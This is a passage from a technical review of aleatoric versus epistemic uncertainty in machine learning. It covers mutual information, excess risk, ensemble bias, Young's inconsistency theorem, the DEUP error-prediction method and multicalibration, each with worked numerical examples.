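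The size of each part depends on the loss. For the same two forecasts, the Brier score gives 0.18 of noise and 0.32 of excess risk, while zero-one loss gives 0.1 and 0.4. The average forecast is a tie between rain and dry, so either choice is optimal if one member's forecast is correct and has an excess risk of 0.8 if the other's is, which averages to 0.4.

Alamri and colleagues use a reversed risk, in which the model supplies the outcomes, and this produces such a pair of terms for each loss. Log loss gives the average entropy and the mutual information. Squared loss on a single yes-or-no label gives the average of θ(1 − θ) and the variance of θ, where θ is a member's probability for that label. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) had proposed these measures separately. On this view, the right measure follows from the loss and from how people will use the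 predictor, so there is no need to argue for a universal definition of epistemic uncertainty.

Alamri and colleagues regard the bias in their decomposition, the divergence between the averaged forecast and the truth, as a check against reality rather than as part of the uncertainty. But anyone estimating the excess risk still has to account for it. For example, when both members forecast 0.5 and the true chance is 0.9, the mutual information is zero but the bias is 0.511 nats.

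### Conflict and ignorance

The best-known criticism comes from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, then argue that mutual information lacks several of them. Their examples concern a learner's belief about an unknown chance θ, expressed as a probability distribution over its possible values. Among the properties are these:

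- The measure is zero when the belief puts all its weight on a single value.
- It is highest when the belief is uniform over all values.
- It does not fall when the belief spreads out around the same average. A strict version requires it to rise.
- It does not change when the belief moves to a new average but keeps its shape.

Mutual information has the zero property but is not highest for a uniform belief. Under a uniform belief about θ, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.5 counts as noise and only 0.193 is mutual information, even though the learner knows nothing about the coin. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when belief is split evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 1. Wimmer and colleagues find this strange, because a learner with that belief already knows that the coin always lands the same way. They conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict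 among hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The ordering makes sense for an estimate of excess risk, though. Under the split belief, learning θ would remove the entire expected loss of a forecast of 0.5. Under the uniform belief, θ may well be close to 0.5, in which case learning it would hardly reduce the loss. A learner can therefore be very ignorant about θ and still expect that ignorance to add little loss.

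The objection that shifting a belief changes the mutual information is valid, but the change is small in the example given. Wimmer and colleagues shift a uniform belief from the interval 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 and report that the mutual information doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, but integrating the entropy over each interval gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. Some change should be expected under log loss, because it penalises the same error in probability more heavily near 0 or 1.

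Wimmer and colleagues' claim about spreading is mistaken. When a belief spreads out around a fixed average, the entropy of the averaged forecast stays the same. Because entropy is concave, the average entropy cannot rise, so the mutual information cannot fall. Their example does not test this property, because it moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5. Two of the rules on their list also conflict, so no measure can satisfy both. The split belief is a spread-out version of the uniform one with the same average, so the strict spreading rule requires a higher value for the split belief, but another rule requires the uniform belief to have the highest value of all.

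Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, repeat the claim about spreading and adopt label-wise variance, which they describe as free of all these violations. Variance stays the same when a belief moves without changing shape. But it is 0.083 for the uniform belief and 0.25 for the split one, so it ranks the two in the same order as mutual information.

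Wimmer and colleagues make a stronger case against the noise estimate. Under a uniform belief, the average entropy is 0.5 nats, but the learner knows only that the true noise is between 0 and 0.693. The estimate doesn't bound the true noise from above or below, and it changes with the learner's belief. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other would then give zero noise, even for a fair coin. Xu and Raginsky's theorem resolves the concern about adding the parts, since they sum to the expected loss when the prior is correct. But a practitioner faces only one of the possible truths, and the theorem guarantees the noise estimate only on average over all of them.

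Wimmer and colleagues observed this effect when they trained both ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation on growing shares of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), from 1 per cent of the training images to all of them. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimated noise started high and fell as the training set grew. The images and labels had not become less noisy, so part of the early estimate must have been error that more data could remove.

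In another test, they shrank the images to a tenth of their original width and height, about three pixels by three. Accuracy collapsed, but mutual information stayed low in most cases. This result is harder to interpret because shrinking an image destroys information, which raises the true noise, and nobody knows how much of the extra loss a better predictor could have avoided.

### Limits of a small ensemble

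Mutual information computed from a small ensemble also tends to be too low, because the ensemble's averaged forecast lies closer to its own members than to the rest of the posterior. Suppose the posterior puts half its weight on a forecast of 0.9 and half on 0.1, so the full mutual information is 0.368 nats, and an ensemble consists of two independent draws. Half the time both members have the same value and the mutual information is zero. The other half of the time it is 0.368 nats, so the average over many such ensembles is 0.184 nats, half the correct value.

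Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, reduce this bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. It multiplies the estimate from N members by N, then subtracts N − 1 times the average estimate from ensembles with one member left out. With two members, this doubles the estimate, which gives the right average in the example. But if the two members predict 0.9 and 0.1, the corrected estimate is 0.736, which is more than the maximum possible for two classes. The correction therefore works better for averages over many inputs than for a single input.

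Christensen and colleagues also show that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of noise and epistemic uncertainty. With five members and two classes, an average entropy of zero means that every member is certain of one class, so the members can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The mutual information must then be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Any intermediate value requires at least one member to be uncertain, which raises the average entropy. For N members, the boundary of the impossible region extends to an average entropy of at most ln 2/N, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten. The paper proves the shape of this boundary for two classes and conjectures it for more.

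This boundary limits the epistemic share of the total when predictions are very confident. Suppose four of five members give a class probability 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The average entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033, or 34 per cent of the total. That is the maximum share for five members and two classes at this total. If the fifth member gives 0.99 instead, the maximum falls to 22 per cent. Ten members with the same total as in the 0.9 case could reach 49 per cent.

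The ceiling helps explain epistemic collapse, the shrinking of mutual information as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues trained EfficientNet image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Larger networks made more confident predictions, and the epistemic share fell to roughly 20 per cent for the largest. The share rose with the number of ensemble members, as the boundary would suggest. But the jackknife-corrected mutual information was mostly flat once there were at least as many members as classes, so much of the increase in the uncorrected values probably came from the bias of small ensembles.

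Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the boundary is the only cause. They cite a proposal by Kirsch (2025) that a large network already averages many predictors internally, which would leave separately trained networks with less to disagree about. Some of the fall may also be correct, because accuracy improved with size and the excess risk may have fallen too. The experiments could not separate these explanations, because the true class probabilities of the images were unknown. The networks were also tested on images from classes they had never seen in training. The mutual information, as the epistemic term, should detect such images better than the average entropy, but the average entropy often did better.

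## Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty

Mutual information measures how much expected loss a learner would avoid by knowing the truth. Many researchers instead define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls it the reducible part of the total.

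The two standards often agree. For the coin of unknown bias in the previous section, more flips bring the mutual information close to zero. But Young gives an example in which all the uncertainty is epistemic by the first standard and no amount of training data reduces it.

### A hidden bit in an unsampled region

Inputs are either 0 or 1, which stand for two regions. Every training input is 0, where labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, every label equals a fixed hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability. The learner knows all of this except the value of J, and has to predict a label at input 1.

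The training data do not help to determine J. Any particular sequence of n coin flips has probability (1/2)ⁿ whether J is 0 or 1, so by Bayes' rule the posterior stays at one half for each value, however large n is. The best forecast is 0.5, whose entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew J would predict the label with certainty, so the noise is zero and the mutual information is 0.693 nats. A single label from input 1 reveals J and reduces the mutual information to zero.

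The mutual information equals the excess risk here. Whatever the value of J, the Bayes predictor gives the correct label a probability of 1, so a forecast of 0.5 has an excess risk of 0.693 nats. But this mutual information comes from the learner's prior, not from the data. Another learner might assume that labels at input 1 are also fair coin flips. It would fit the training data equally well and make the same forecast with the same excess risk, but its mutual information would be zero.

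### The inconsistency theorem

Young uses the example to prove that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both of these statements:

- **Measure:** epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information.
- **Definition:** epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The measure counts all 0.693 nats at input 1 as epistemic, but they never vanish with more data, so none of them are epistemic under the definition. If uncertainty is either epistemic or noise, the definition implies that they are noise, which contradicts the fact that the noise is zero.

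Young's solution is to divide uncertainty into three parts according to what would remove it. Let E be the mutual information now, and E₁ the lowest value it can reach with any amount of further data from the training distribution. Let E₂ be the lowest value it can reach if the learner may also collect data elsewhere. Then E − E₁ is the uncertainty that more of the same data can remove, and E₁ − E₂ is the uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. Noise remains even when J is known. In nats:

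| Prediction | Noise | Removable by more of the same data | Removable only by data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label at input 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| First flip of a coin with a uniform prior on its bias | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Label at input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Label at input 1, with a 10 per cent chance of a wrong label | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |

### Noisy labels and rare samples

In the noisy version of the example, each label at input 1 differs from J with probability ε. Data from input 0 still have no effect, so the mutual information stays at ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin with bias ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.368 nats.

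Labels from input 1 reduce epistemic uncertainty quickly. One label lowers its expected value to 0.146 nats, and two lower it to 0.083. Young proves that after k such labels the expected value is at most ρᵏ, where ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Here ρ is 0.6, so after ten labels the expected value is at most about 0.006 nats.

The contradiction arises only if the training distribution never includes input 1. If a small share η of training inputs come from there, enough data will reveal J, and the usual definition holds again. But with a fixed number of examples, a rarely sampled region can be almost as uninformative as one that is never sampled. Young shows that at least a quarter of the original mutual information remains as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1/2. If one training input in a thousand is 1 and ε is 0.1, this guarantees that at least 0.092 nats remain after 780 examples. After 10,000 examples,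 at most 0.018 nats remain.

### When more data raises the epistemic term

Young also derives an exact formula for how much a new observation Z reduces the mutual information between J and the outcome Y:

reduction = I(J; Z | data) − I(J; Z | Y, data)

The first term is the information Z gives about J, and the second is the information Z gives about J once Y is known. If the second is larger, observing Z raises the epistemic term.

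Suppose J and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match. Before the predictor observes Z, learning J would not help it predict Y, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about Y are noise. After it observes Z, learning J would reveal Y, so all 0.693 nats are epistemic. The forecast for Y is still 0.5, and its expected loss has not changed.

Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. Young's example uses Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions whose values at nearby inputs tend to be similar. Two candidate processes are identical between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but one has a larger amplitude outside that range. The training examples therefore provide no evidence about which candidate is right. Yet at x = 4, the mutual information between the choice of process and the outcome rises from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145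 with 32. Before training, both processes predict zero on average at x = 4. Training examples near the edge of the range then move the two predictions away from zero by different amounts, so the predictions differ more.

This is consistent with Xu and Raginsky's proof that the minimum excess risk never rises with more data, because the proof assumes that once the parameters are known, the training data give no further information about the new outcome. The Gaussian process example violates this assumption, since someone who knows which process is right still does not know the function, and the training data help to predict it. Young's formula therefore counts ignorance about the function as part of the noise. More data move some of this uncertainty into the epistemic term, which rises by no more than this part of the noise falls. If the unknown is the whole function, its mutual information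 with the outcome cannot rise, as Xu and Raginsky's result requires.

In the two-region example, their assumption holds, and the mutual information stays constant. Their rate of d/(2n) does not apply there because it requires the query to come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

Young turns the result into a statistical test. If training data carry no information about J, the mutual information cannot fall as the dataset grows, so a significant fall shows that they carry some. In simulations, the test detected the fall in all ten runs where the data were informative and gave no false alarms in ten runs where they were not. The test requires a known list of candidate processes, and if the mutual information stays flat, that may only mean that learning is slow.

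### The dispute over "reducible"

One can defend the usual definition by taking "reducible" to mean reducible in principle, by some data. Uncertainty about the hidden bit then counts as epistemic, because one label from input 1 would reveal the bit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman come close to this reading when they write that additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. To someone who knows no Swahili, the answer is as uncertain as a coin flip, but a dictionary would settle it, while seeing more coin flips would not settle the next one. They also say that the distinction depends on the setting, including the available inputs and the class of models.

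Young replies that this defence abandons the definition as stated. It makes reducibility depend on which data someone could collect, which is the point of the three-way division. If data from any source is allowed, the definition agrees with mutual information again but can no longer be used to predict the effect of more training data.

Allowing any kind of data also makes epistemic uncertainty harder to distinguish from noise, since a new input, such as the barometer in the earlier example, can reduce noise. Heiss and colleagues therefore avoid the phrase "more data" and distinguish the rows of a dataset from its columns. More rows, meaning labelled examples, can reduce epistemic uncertainty without affecting the noise. More columns, meaning input variables, can reduce the noise but tend to increase epistemic uncertainty. Where the rows come from also matters, because in Young's example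 a million rows at input 0 provide no information about input 1.

Young argues that the literal definition survives in practice even if few researchers would defend it. Some validate an estimator by showing that its values shrink as the training set grows, and one widely used method builds this shrinkage into its formula. Both practices would mislead at input 1. Young's criticism of active learning is less convincing. It holds for a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of its usual data, which would be wasted effort. But a system that obtains a label for the uncertain input itself would choose input 1 and learn J immediately. The criterion of Houlsby and colleagues selects input 1 whenever it is among the candidates.

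In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. They add that the distinction matters in practice because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose a system forecasts 0.5 for each of a thousand labels. If the labels are independent coin flips, about 500 will be ones. If they all equal the same hidden bit, either all or none will be ones. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but a user can rely on errors to average out only in the first.

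*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines the reducible part of a model's uncertainty as the expected fall in that uncertainty as the model receives unlimited new data. This quantity depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. For example, the reducible uncertainty at input 1 is zero if the policy samples only input 0, but 0.693 nats if it also samples input 1. The policy stops mattering only under strict conditions, such as a correct Bayesian model, exact updating and samples that densely cover the input space.

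On this view, mutual information only estimates the long-run reduction in uncertainty, and the estimate can be poor even when the policy is suitable. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the estimate before any flips is 0.193 nats. If the coin is fair, the uncertainty starts at 0.693 nats, dips after the first flip, and returns to 0.693 as the flips accumulate, so the true long-run reduction is zero. If the coin always lands heads, the reduction is 0.693 nats. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a limited number of new examples, because infinite data is never available.

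A model's uncertainty after unlimited data can also differ from the noise. If the true chance of heads is 0.9, the earlier learner that allows only a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance will forecast 0.7 after unlimited flips. The entropy of that forecast is 0.611 nats, which is irreducible for that learner under the definition of Bickford Smith and colleagues, but the true noise is only 0.325 nats.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a related disagreement in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference. When a straight line is the wrong model, some researchers count its remaining error as aleatoric, because more data cannot remove it. Others count it as epistemic, because a better model class could. Kirchhof and colleagues also consider a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Its uncertainty is irreducible given the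 conversation so far, but asking another question could reduce it. They recommend stating the source of the uncertainty and the task, because the two labels are not specific enough.

In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan and colleagues (2023) likewise treat the source of uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions. Variation among human annotators comes from the data, so it usually counts as irreducible, but clearer guidelines could reduce it.

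### Excess risk outside the training distribution

The definition of excess risk avoids much of this dispute because it does not depend on how the excess could be reduced. The 0.693 nats at input 1 are excess whether or not labels for that input are available, and the straight line's remaining error is also excess.

Estimating that excess still requires relevant data, and a held-out set from the training distribution contains no information about input 1. Suppose one predictor forecasts 0.5 at both inputs, while a second forecasts 0.5 at input 0 and 0.99 at input 1. Both have a held-out loss of 0.693 nats, all of it from noise. At input 1, the first predictor has an excess of 0.693 nats, while the second has an excess of 0.01 nats if J is 1 and 4.61 nats if J is 0. Held-out loss is an upper limit on the average excess only for inputs from the same distribution, so it does not limit the excess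 at input 1.

Young says that the cautious predictor passes every calibration check, or test of whether forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. This is true if the check averages over many problems, each with a new hidden bit, or uses only data from input 0. But in a single problem, J is fixed and all labels at input 1 are the same, so a few of those labels would show that 0.5 is a poor forecast.

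If input 1 is rare both in training and in use, it adds little to the average excess. At one query in a thousand, an excess of 4.61 nats adds only 0.0046 nats. But a held-out set of 1,000 examples would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no label from input 1, and the average would be a poor guide to the excess there. If input 1 later becomes more common in use than it was in training, the average excess will rise, and the original held-out loss will not reflect the increase.

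## Training a second model to predict the error

Unlike disagreement and mutual information, held-out losses include errors that all members of an ensemble share. In Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's loss at each input, then subtract an estimate of the noise from that prediction. The second model can learn the total risk from ordinary labelled examples, but the noise estimate must come from another source. Any error in the noise estimate carries over in full to the estimate of excess risk.

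### From held-out losses to excess risk

With a fixed training set, the method has four steps:

1. Train the main predictor f on the training set.
2. Compute its loss l(y, f(x)) on every example in a separate validation set.
3. Train an error predictor e(x) to predict those losses from the inputs, under squared error.
4. Subtract a noise estimate a(x) to get u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

Squared error suits the third step because the prediction that minimizes it is the mean. With enough data and a flexible enough model, e(x) approaches the mean loss at x, which is the pointwise risk R(f, x). If a(x) also equals the true noise, u(x) is the excess risk. The losses must come from examples outside f's training set, or e(x) would usually be too low.

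In the earlier regression example, the true mean is 10, the noise variance is 4 and the prediction is 13. The risk is 13, of which 4 is noise and 9 is excess. If the outcome is Gaussian, individual losses at this input have a standard deviation of 13.3, slightly more than their mean, so a single held-out loss is a poor estimate of the risk. An average of 100 such losses still has a standard error of 1.3. In practice, the error predictor rarely gets the same input twice and has to pool losses from inputs it treats as similar. It can also be misspecified.

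### Choosing the noise estimate

Lahlou and colleagues give three options for a(x):

- If the outcome is known to have no noise, a(x) is zero and the predicted loss is all excess.
- If someone can measure the outcome more than once at the same input, the variance of those repeats estimates the noise under squared loss. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, the estimate is ½(y₁ − y₂)². A second regression then extends these estimates to other inputs.
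- If neither applies, a(x) can be set to zero anyway, which makes u(x) a pessimistic estimate of the excess.

A known margin of error for a measuring instrument can also serve as a(x). In the running example, with e(x) exactly right at 13, the choice of a(x) gives these results:

| a(x) | Possible source | u(x) | True excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Repeated measurements | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | No noise estimate | 13 | 9 |
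| 13 | A network's own variance output | 0 | 9 |

The case in the last row is a realistic danger, because a network's variance output can absorb its bias, as an earlier section showed. Subtracting that variance then removes the error that DEUP was meant to find. An ensemble's noise estimate can be even worse. For the members stuck at 12, 13 and 14, the noise estimate is 13.67 and the risk of their mean prediction is 13, so u(x) is −0.67. This value is the negative of the members' disagreement, whatever the true excess risk is.

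Setting a(x) to zero is safer, but it can put inputs in the wrong order. An input with noise 16 and excess 1 has a risk of 17, so it ranks above the input in the example, whose excess is 9. Lahlou and colleagues recommend this option mainly for ranking inputs, and only where there is no reason to expect the noise to vary much between them.

### When the training set keeps growing

DEUP's main intended use is interactive learning, where a system repeatedly chooses an input, observes its outcome and retrains. Such a system usually cannot spare a validation set. But every new outcome is a held-out example until the system trains on it, so each round can supply a loss for the error predictor:

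1. Fit the main predictor to the data so far.
2. Fit the error predictor to the losses so far.
3. Use the prediction and u(x) to choose a new input, then observe its outcome.
4. Record the current predictor's loss on that outcome.
5. Add the example to the training data and repeat.

These losses come from different versions of the main predictor, so they can be out of date. Suppose the predictor makes a squared error of 9 at x, then trains on the outcome. Its error there drops close to zero, but the stored loss is still 9. An error predictor that sees only x would keep predicting a large error, and the system would keep returning to an input it has already learned.

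Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor features that depend on the training data as well as on x. These are an estimate of the density of the training data around x, the variance of a Gaussian process or an ensemble at x, and a bit that records whether x is in the training set. After the system trains on x, the density rises and the variance falls, so the error predictor can forecast a smaller error. Lahlou and colleagues think taking the dataset into account also answers an objection by Bengs and colleagues (2022), which the next section explains.

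At the start, the error predictor has no losses to learn from, so the system splits its initial data into parts, trains a temporary predictor on all but one, and records the losses on the part left out. Training the whole method, including the density and variance features, takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks.

### Experiments without noise

In the simplest demonstration, Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function lay well outside the band given by the process's standard deviation. A second process, fitted with five extra points, had a standard deviation of almost zero everywhere, which did not show that the first had been badly overconfident. DEUP learned from held-out points how the first process's variance related to its squared errors, and gave much larger uncertainties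 in the gap.

They then used DEUP to search for the maximum of the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local maxima. The search chose each new point by expected improvement, a rule that favours high predicted values and high uncertainty. In ten dimensions, starting from 20 points, the search with DEUP consistently reached the global maximum, while the same search with a Gaussian process's own variance got stuck. DEUP also improved TuRBO, a leading method for such problems, when each search was limited to 120 evaluations, and the improvement was larger in higher dimensions. Each result comes from only three runs.

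The outcomes in both problems are noiseless, so setting a(x) to zero was correct. On the Ackley function, the error predictor overfitted when given both x and the Gaussian process's variance, so it was given only the variance. It could correct the scale of the variance, but its estimate was the same for any two inputs with equal variance, even if the Gaussian process's bias differed between them.

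The error predictor also learned to predict the logarithm of the squared error, since errors varied over several orders of magnitude. This changes what it estimates, because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of the average. For Gaussian errors centred on zero, exponentiating the average logarithm gives only 28 per cent of the mean squared error. This constant factor does not change a ranking, but anyone subtracting a noise variance has to correct for it first.

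### Experiments that ignored the noise

In the remaining main experiments, Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract a noise estimate, so the results concern predicted total loss. The smallest experiment was a reinforcement-learning test in which an agent balanced a pole on a cart. The agent received a bonus for exploring where the error predictor predicted large errors, and it learned faster than three alternatives, including one that used an ensemble.

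Lahlou and colleagues tested the method on a more realistic problem, predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. They used 1,385 pairs tested on one cell line and trained the error predictor on the half of the training data that they withheld from the main predictor. Its predicted errors had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual errors on test pairs, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout.

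The sizes of the predicted errors were less accurate. Lahlou and colleagues write that DEUP captured the right order of magnitude, but intervals meant to contain 68 per cent of outcomes contained only 36 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the ensemble's intervals. DEUP did much better than the alternatives, but its estimate, which was meant to be pessimistic, was too low even for total error. Setting a(x) to zero guarantees an upper estimate only if e(x) is not too low. Biological experiments are also noisy, and Lahlou and colleagues note that with repeated experiments they could have subtracted that noise.

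In the image experiment, Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The correct answer for every house number was "none of the classes", so any confidence in a class counted as loss. To give the error predictor examples of unfamiliar images, they repeatedly trained temporary classifiers on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the classifiers' losses on the other two.

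The rank correlation measures how well the uncertainty estimates sort the SVHN images by actual loss. The AUROC is the probability that a random SVHN image receives a higher uncertainty estimate than a random CIFAR-10 image.

| Method | Rank correlation with loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DUE (a network combined with a Gaussian process) | 0.378 | 0.929 |
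| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |

DEUP was therefore no better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images, but somewhat better at predicting which of them would cause the largest losses. Part of this advantage may come from DEUP, unlike the ensemble, being trained on the same kind of loss that the test measured. With a larger network, the correlations were 0.465 for DEUP and 0.401 for the ensemble.

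The choice of features mattered about as much as the choice of method. An error predictor given only the image scored 0.352, lower than the DUE variance alone. One given density and variance scored 0.419, and adding the image lowered the score to 0.382. On a one-dimensional optimisation problem, however, adding the input x helped.

Lahlou and colleagues ignored noise here because measuring how much human labellers disagree would have required a separate study. For the SVHN images this makes no difference, since every label is "none of the classes" and all of the loss is excess risk. The test therefore could not show whether DEUP can distinguish noisy inputs from badly predicted ones.

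### The experiment with a noise estimate

Only an appendix tests the subtraction, by repeating the Gaussian process demonstration with Gaussian noise added to the outcomes. Lahlou and colleagues trained a second Gaussian process to predict the first one's squared error, using extra held-out data from sparsely covered areas because the losses were now noisy too. They also drew a second outcome at each training input, fitted a straight line to the values of ½(y₁ − y₂)², and used that line as a(x).

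The result is a plot, with no score for how closely u(x) matched the true excess risk. At some inputs u(x) was negative, although excess risk cannot be negative. This happens because e(x) and a(x) come from separately trained models, and nothing forces the predicted loss e(x) to be larger than a(x).

Lahlou and colleagues suggest clipping negative estimates to zero in practice. This removes impossible values but biases the estimates upward. If the true excess risk is zero and u(x) has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1.3, as it would with 100 losses in the running example, the clipped estimate averages about 0.5. If the true excess risk were zero everywhere, the estimate would still be positive at about half of the inputs.

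### When an error predictor beats the model's own estimate

A classifier that outputs probabilities implies an estimate of its own loss. If it gives rain a probability of 0.6, the estimate is the expected loss of that forecast when the true chance of rain is 0.6. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, asked when a trained error predictor can improve on this self-estimate.

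Let q be the forecast, p the true probability, and S(q) the self-estimate, which is the entropy under log loss and q(1 − q) under squared error on a yes-or-no label. For any proper loss,

l(y, q) = S(q) + (y − q) S′(q)

where S′ is the slope of S. Averaging over outcomes replaces y with p, which gives the straight line from the first section that touches the arch at q. For the forecast of 0.6 when the true chance is 0.9, the self-estimate under log loss is 0.673 nats and the slope is −0.405. The risk is 0.673 − 0.3 × 0.405, or 0.551 nats, as before. This forecaster does better than its own forecasts imply and still has an excess of 0.226 nats, so the gap between actual and expected loss is not the excess risk.

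The self-estimate differs from the actual loss by (y − q) S′(q). Since q and S′(q) are already known, a second model can improve on the self-estimate only by predicting y − q, the error in the forecast itself, and that prediction can also be used to improve the forecast.

The barometer from the first section provides an example. Rain is certain on half of the mornings, when the barometer reads low, and has a chance of 0.8 on the other half. A forecaster without the barometer says 0.9 every morning. These are the results under squared error:

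| Barometer | Self-estimate | True risk | Noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| High | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

An error predictor given only the forecast cannot improve on the self-estimate, because the average loss over all mornings is 0.09. One that is also given the barometer reading can predict 0.17 on high-barometer mornings and 0.01 on the others. It would correctly rate the forecast as 17 times as risky on high-barometer mornings, but the excess risk is the same on both kinds. Using the self-estimate as a(x) would not recover the excess either, since u(x) would be 0.08 on high-barometer mornings and −0.08 on the others.

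In this case, solving the formula for p converts the two predicted losses into the correct probabilities, 1 and 0.8, which give the noise and the excess directly. But this works only as far as the error predictor can tell mornings apart. If an unrecorded variable determined the weather on the high-barometer mornings, the calculation would still return 0.8 and count 0.16 as noise.

Gollakota and colleagues connect this to multicalibration, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every subgroup (such as mornings with low barometer readings) in a chosen collection. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of E[(y − q)c] over a set of test functions c, which may depend on the forecast and the inputs.

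The proof is short. Let r = (y − q) S′(q) be the error in the self-estimate, and δ the amount by which the error predictor differs from the self-estimate. The advantage of the error predictor is the reduction in mean squared error:

E[r²] − E[(r − δ)²] = 2 E[rδ] − E[δ²]

The advantage can be positive only if E[rδ] is positive. E[rδ] is the average of (y − q) weighted by δ S′(q), so a positive value is a multicalibration failure with test function δ S′(q). An advantage of α implies a failure of at least α/2. Conversely, a failure of size β with a test function of this form means that some error predictor has an advantage of at least β². In the barometer example, the advantage and the failure are both 0.0064.

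The factor S′(q) creates a blind spot at a forecast of 0.5. The loss there is the same whether or not it rains, so the slope is zero and the self-estimate is always exactly right. In Young's two-region example, a forecast of 0.5 therefore has the same log loss on every label, whether that loss is all noise or all excess. Even when the validation set covers both regions, the losses can't be used to tell noise from excess, but the labels can. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots.

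They tested the link on two public datasets, on credit defaults and bank marketing, with six kinds of classifier and four kinds of error predictor. The error predictors had a larger advantage over classifiers with worse calibration in their worst subgroup. The advantage was negligible over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated.

Some networks have a second output that predicts their own loss. According to the theory, either that output adds little to the self-estimate by the end of training or the main prediction still has a fault that training could have fixed. The second output may still help during training by exposing such faults. An error predictor is also useful when it has information that the main model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere and can give the error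 predictor its patients' medical histories as well.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that can abstain, using zero-one loss. Such a classifier falls short of the ideal when it misranks its answers by their chance of being wrong, and how far it falls short depends on how well it can predict its own mistakes. The ranking is based on total error, which includes noise, so a classifier that ranks perfectly could still abstain on every fair coin flip.

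The theory covers yes-or-no labels. A regression model that outputs only a mean gives no estimate of its own error, so an error predictor adds information the model doesn't provide.

### Ranking shares

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) adapted DEUP to a model that ranks up to 100 AI-linked American shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The loss is the distance between a share's predicted and actual percentile, so a share ranked at the 90th percentile that ends at the 40th has a loss of 0.5. The error predictor learned from the losses of earlier periods, using each share's rank and score along with measures of volatility and market conditions. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.192 with the actual losses.

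Noise was harder to estimate. Sanderink tried the spread of returns across shares, the spread left after removing sector and momentum effects, and a separate model of each share's losses. None predicted how hard the ranking would be at 20 days, although the third worked at 60. Sanderink settled on the 10th percentile of losses over a past window of 60 trading days, and clipped negative values of u(x) to zero. This noise estimate is the same for every share on a given day, so subtracting it cannot change that day's order of shares, except where clipping creates ties.

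A low percentile of individual losses is also not an estimate of the noise, which is the average loss of the best predictor. If returns were completely unpredictable, every ranking would have an average loss of 0.333, all of it noise. The 10th percentile of the losses would be 0.051, so the procedure would still give an average "epistemic" loss of 0.28. The study's averages were 0.259 during a 2024 market episode when the model failed and 0.271 at other times.

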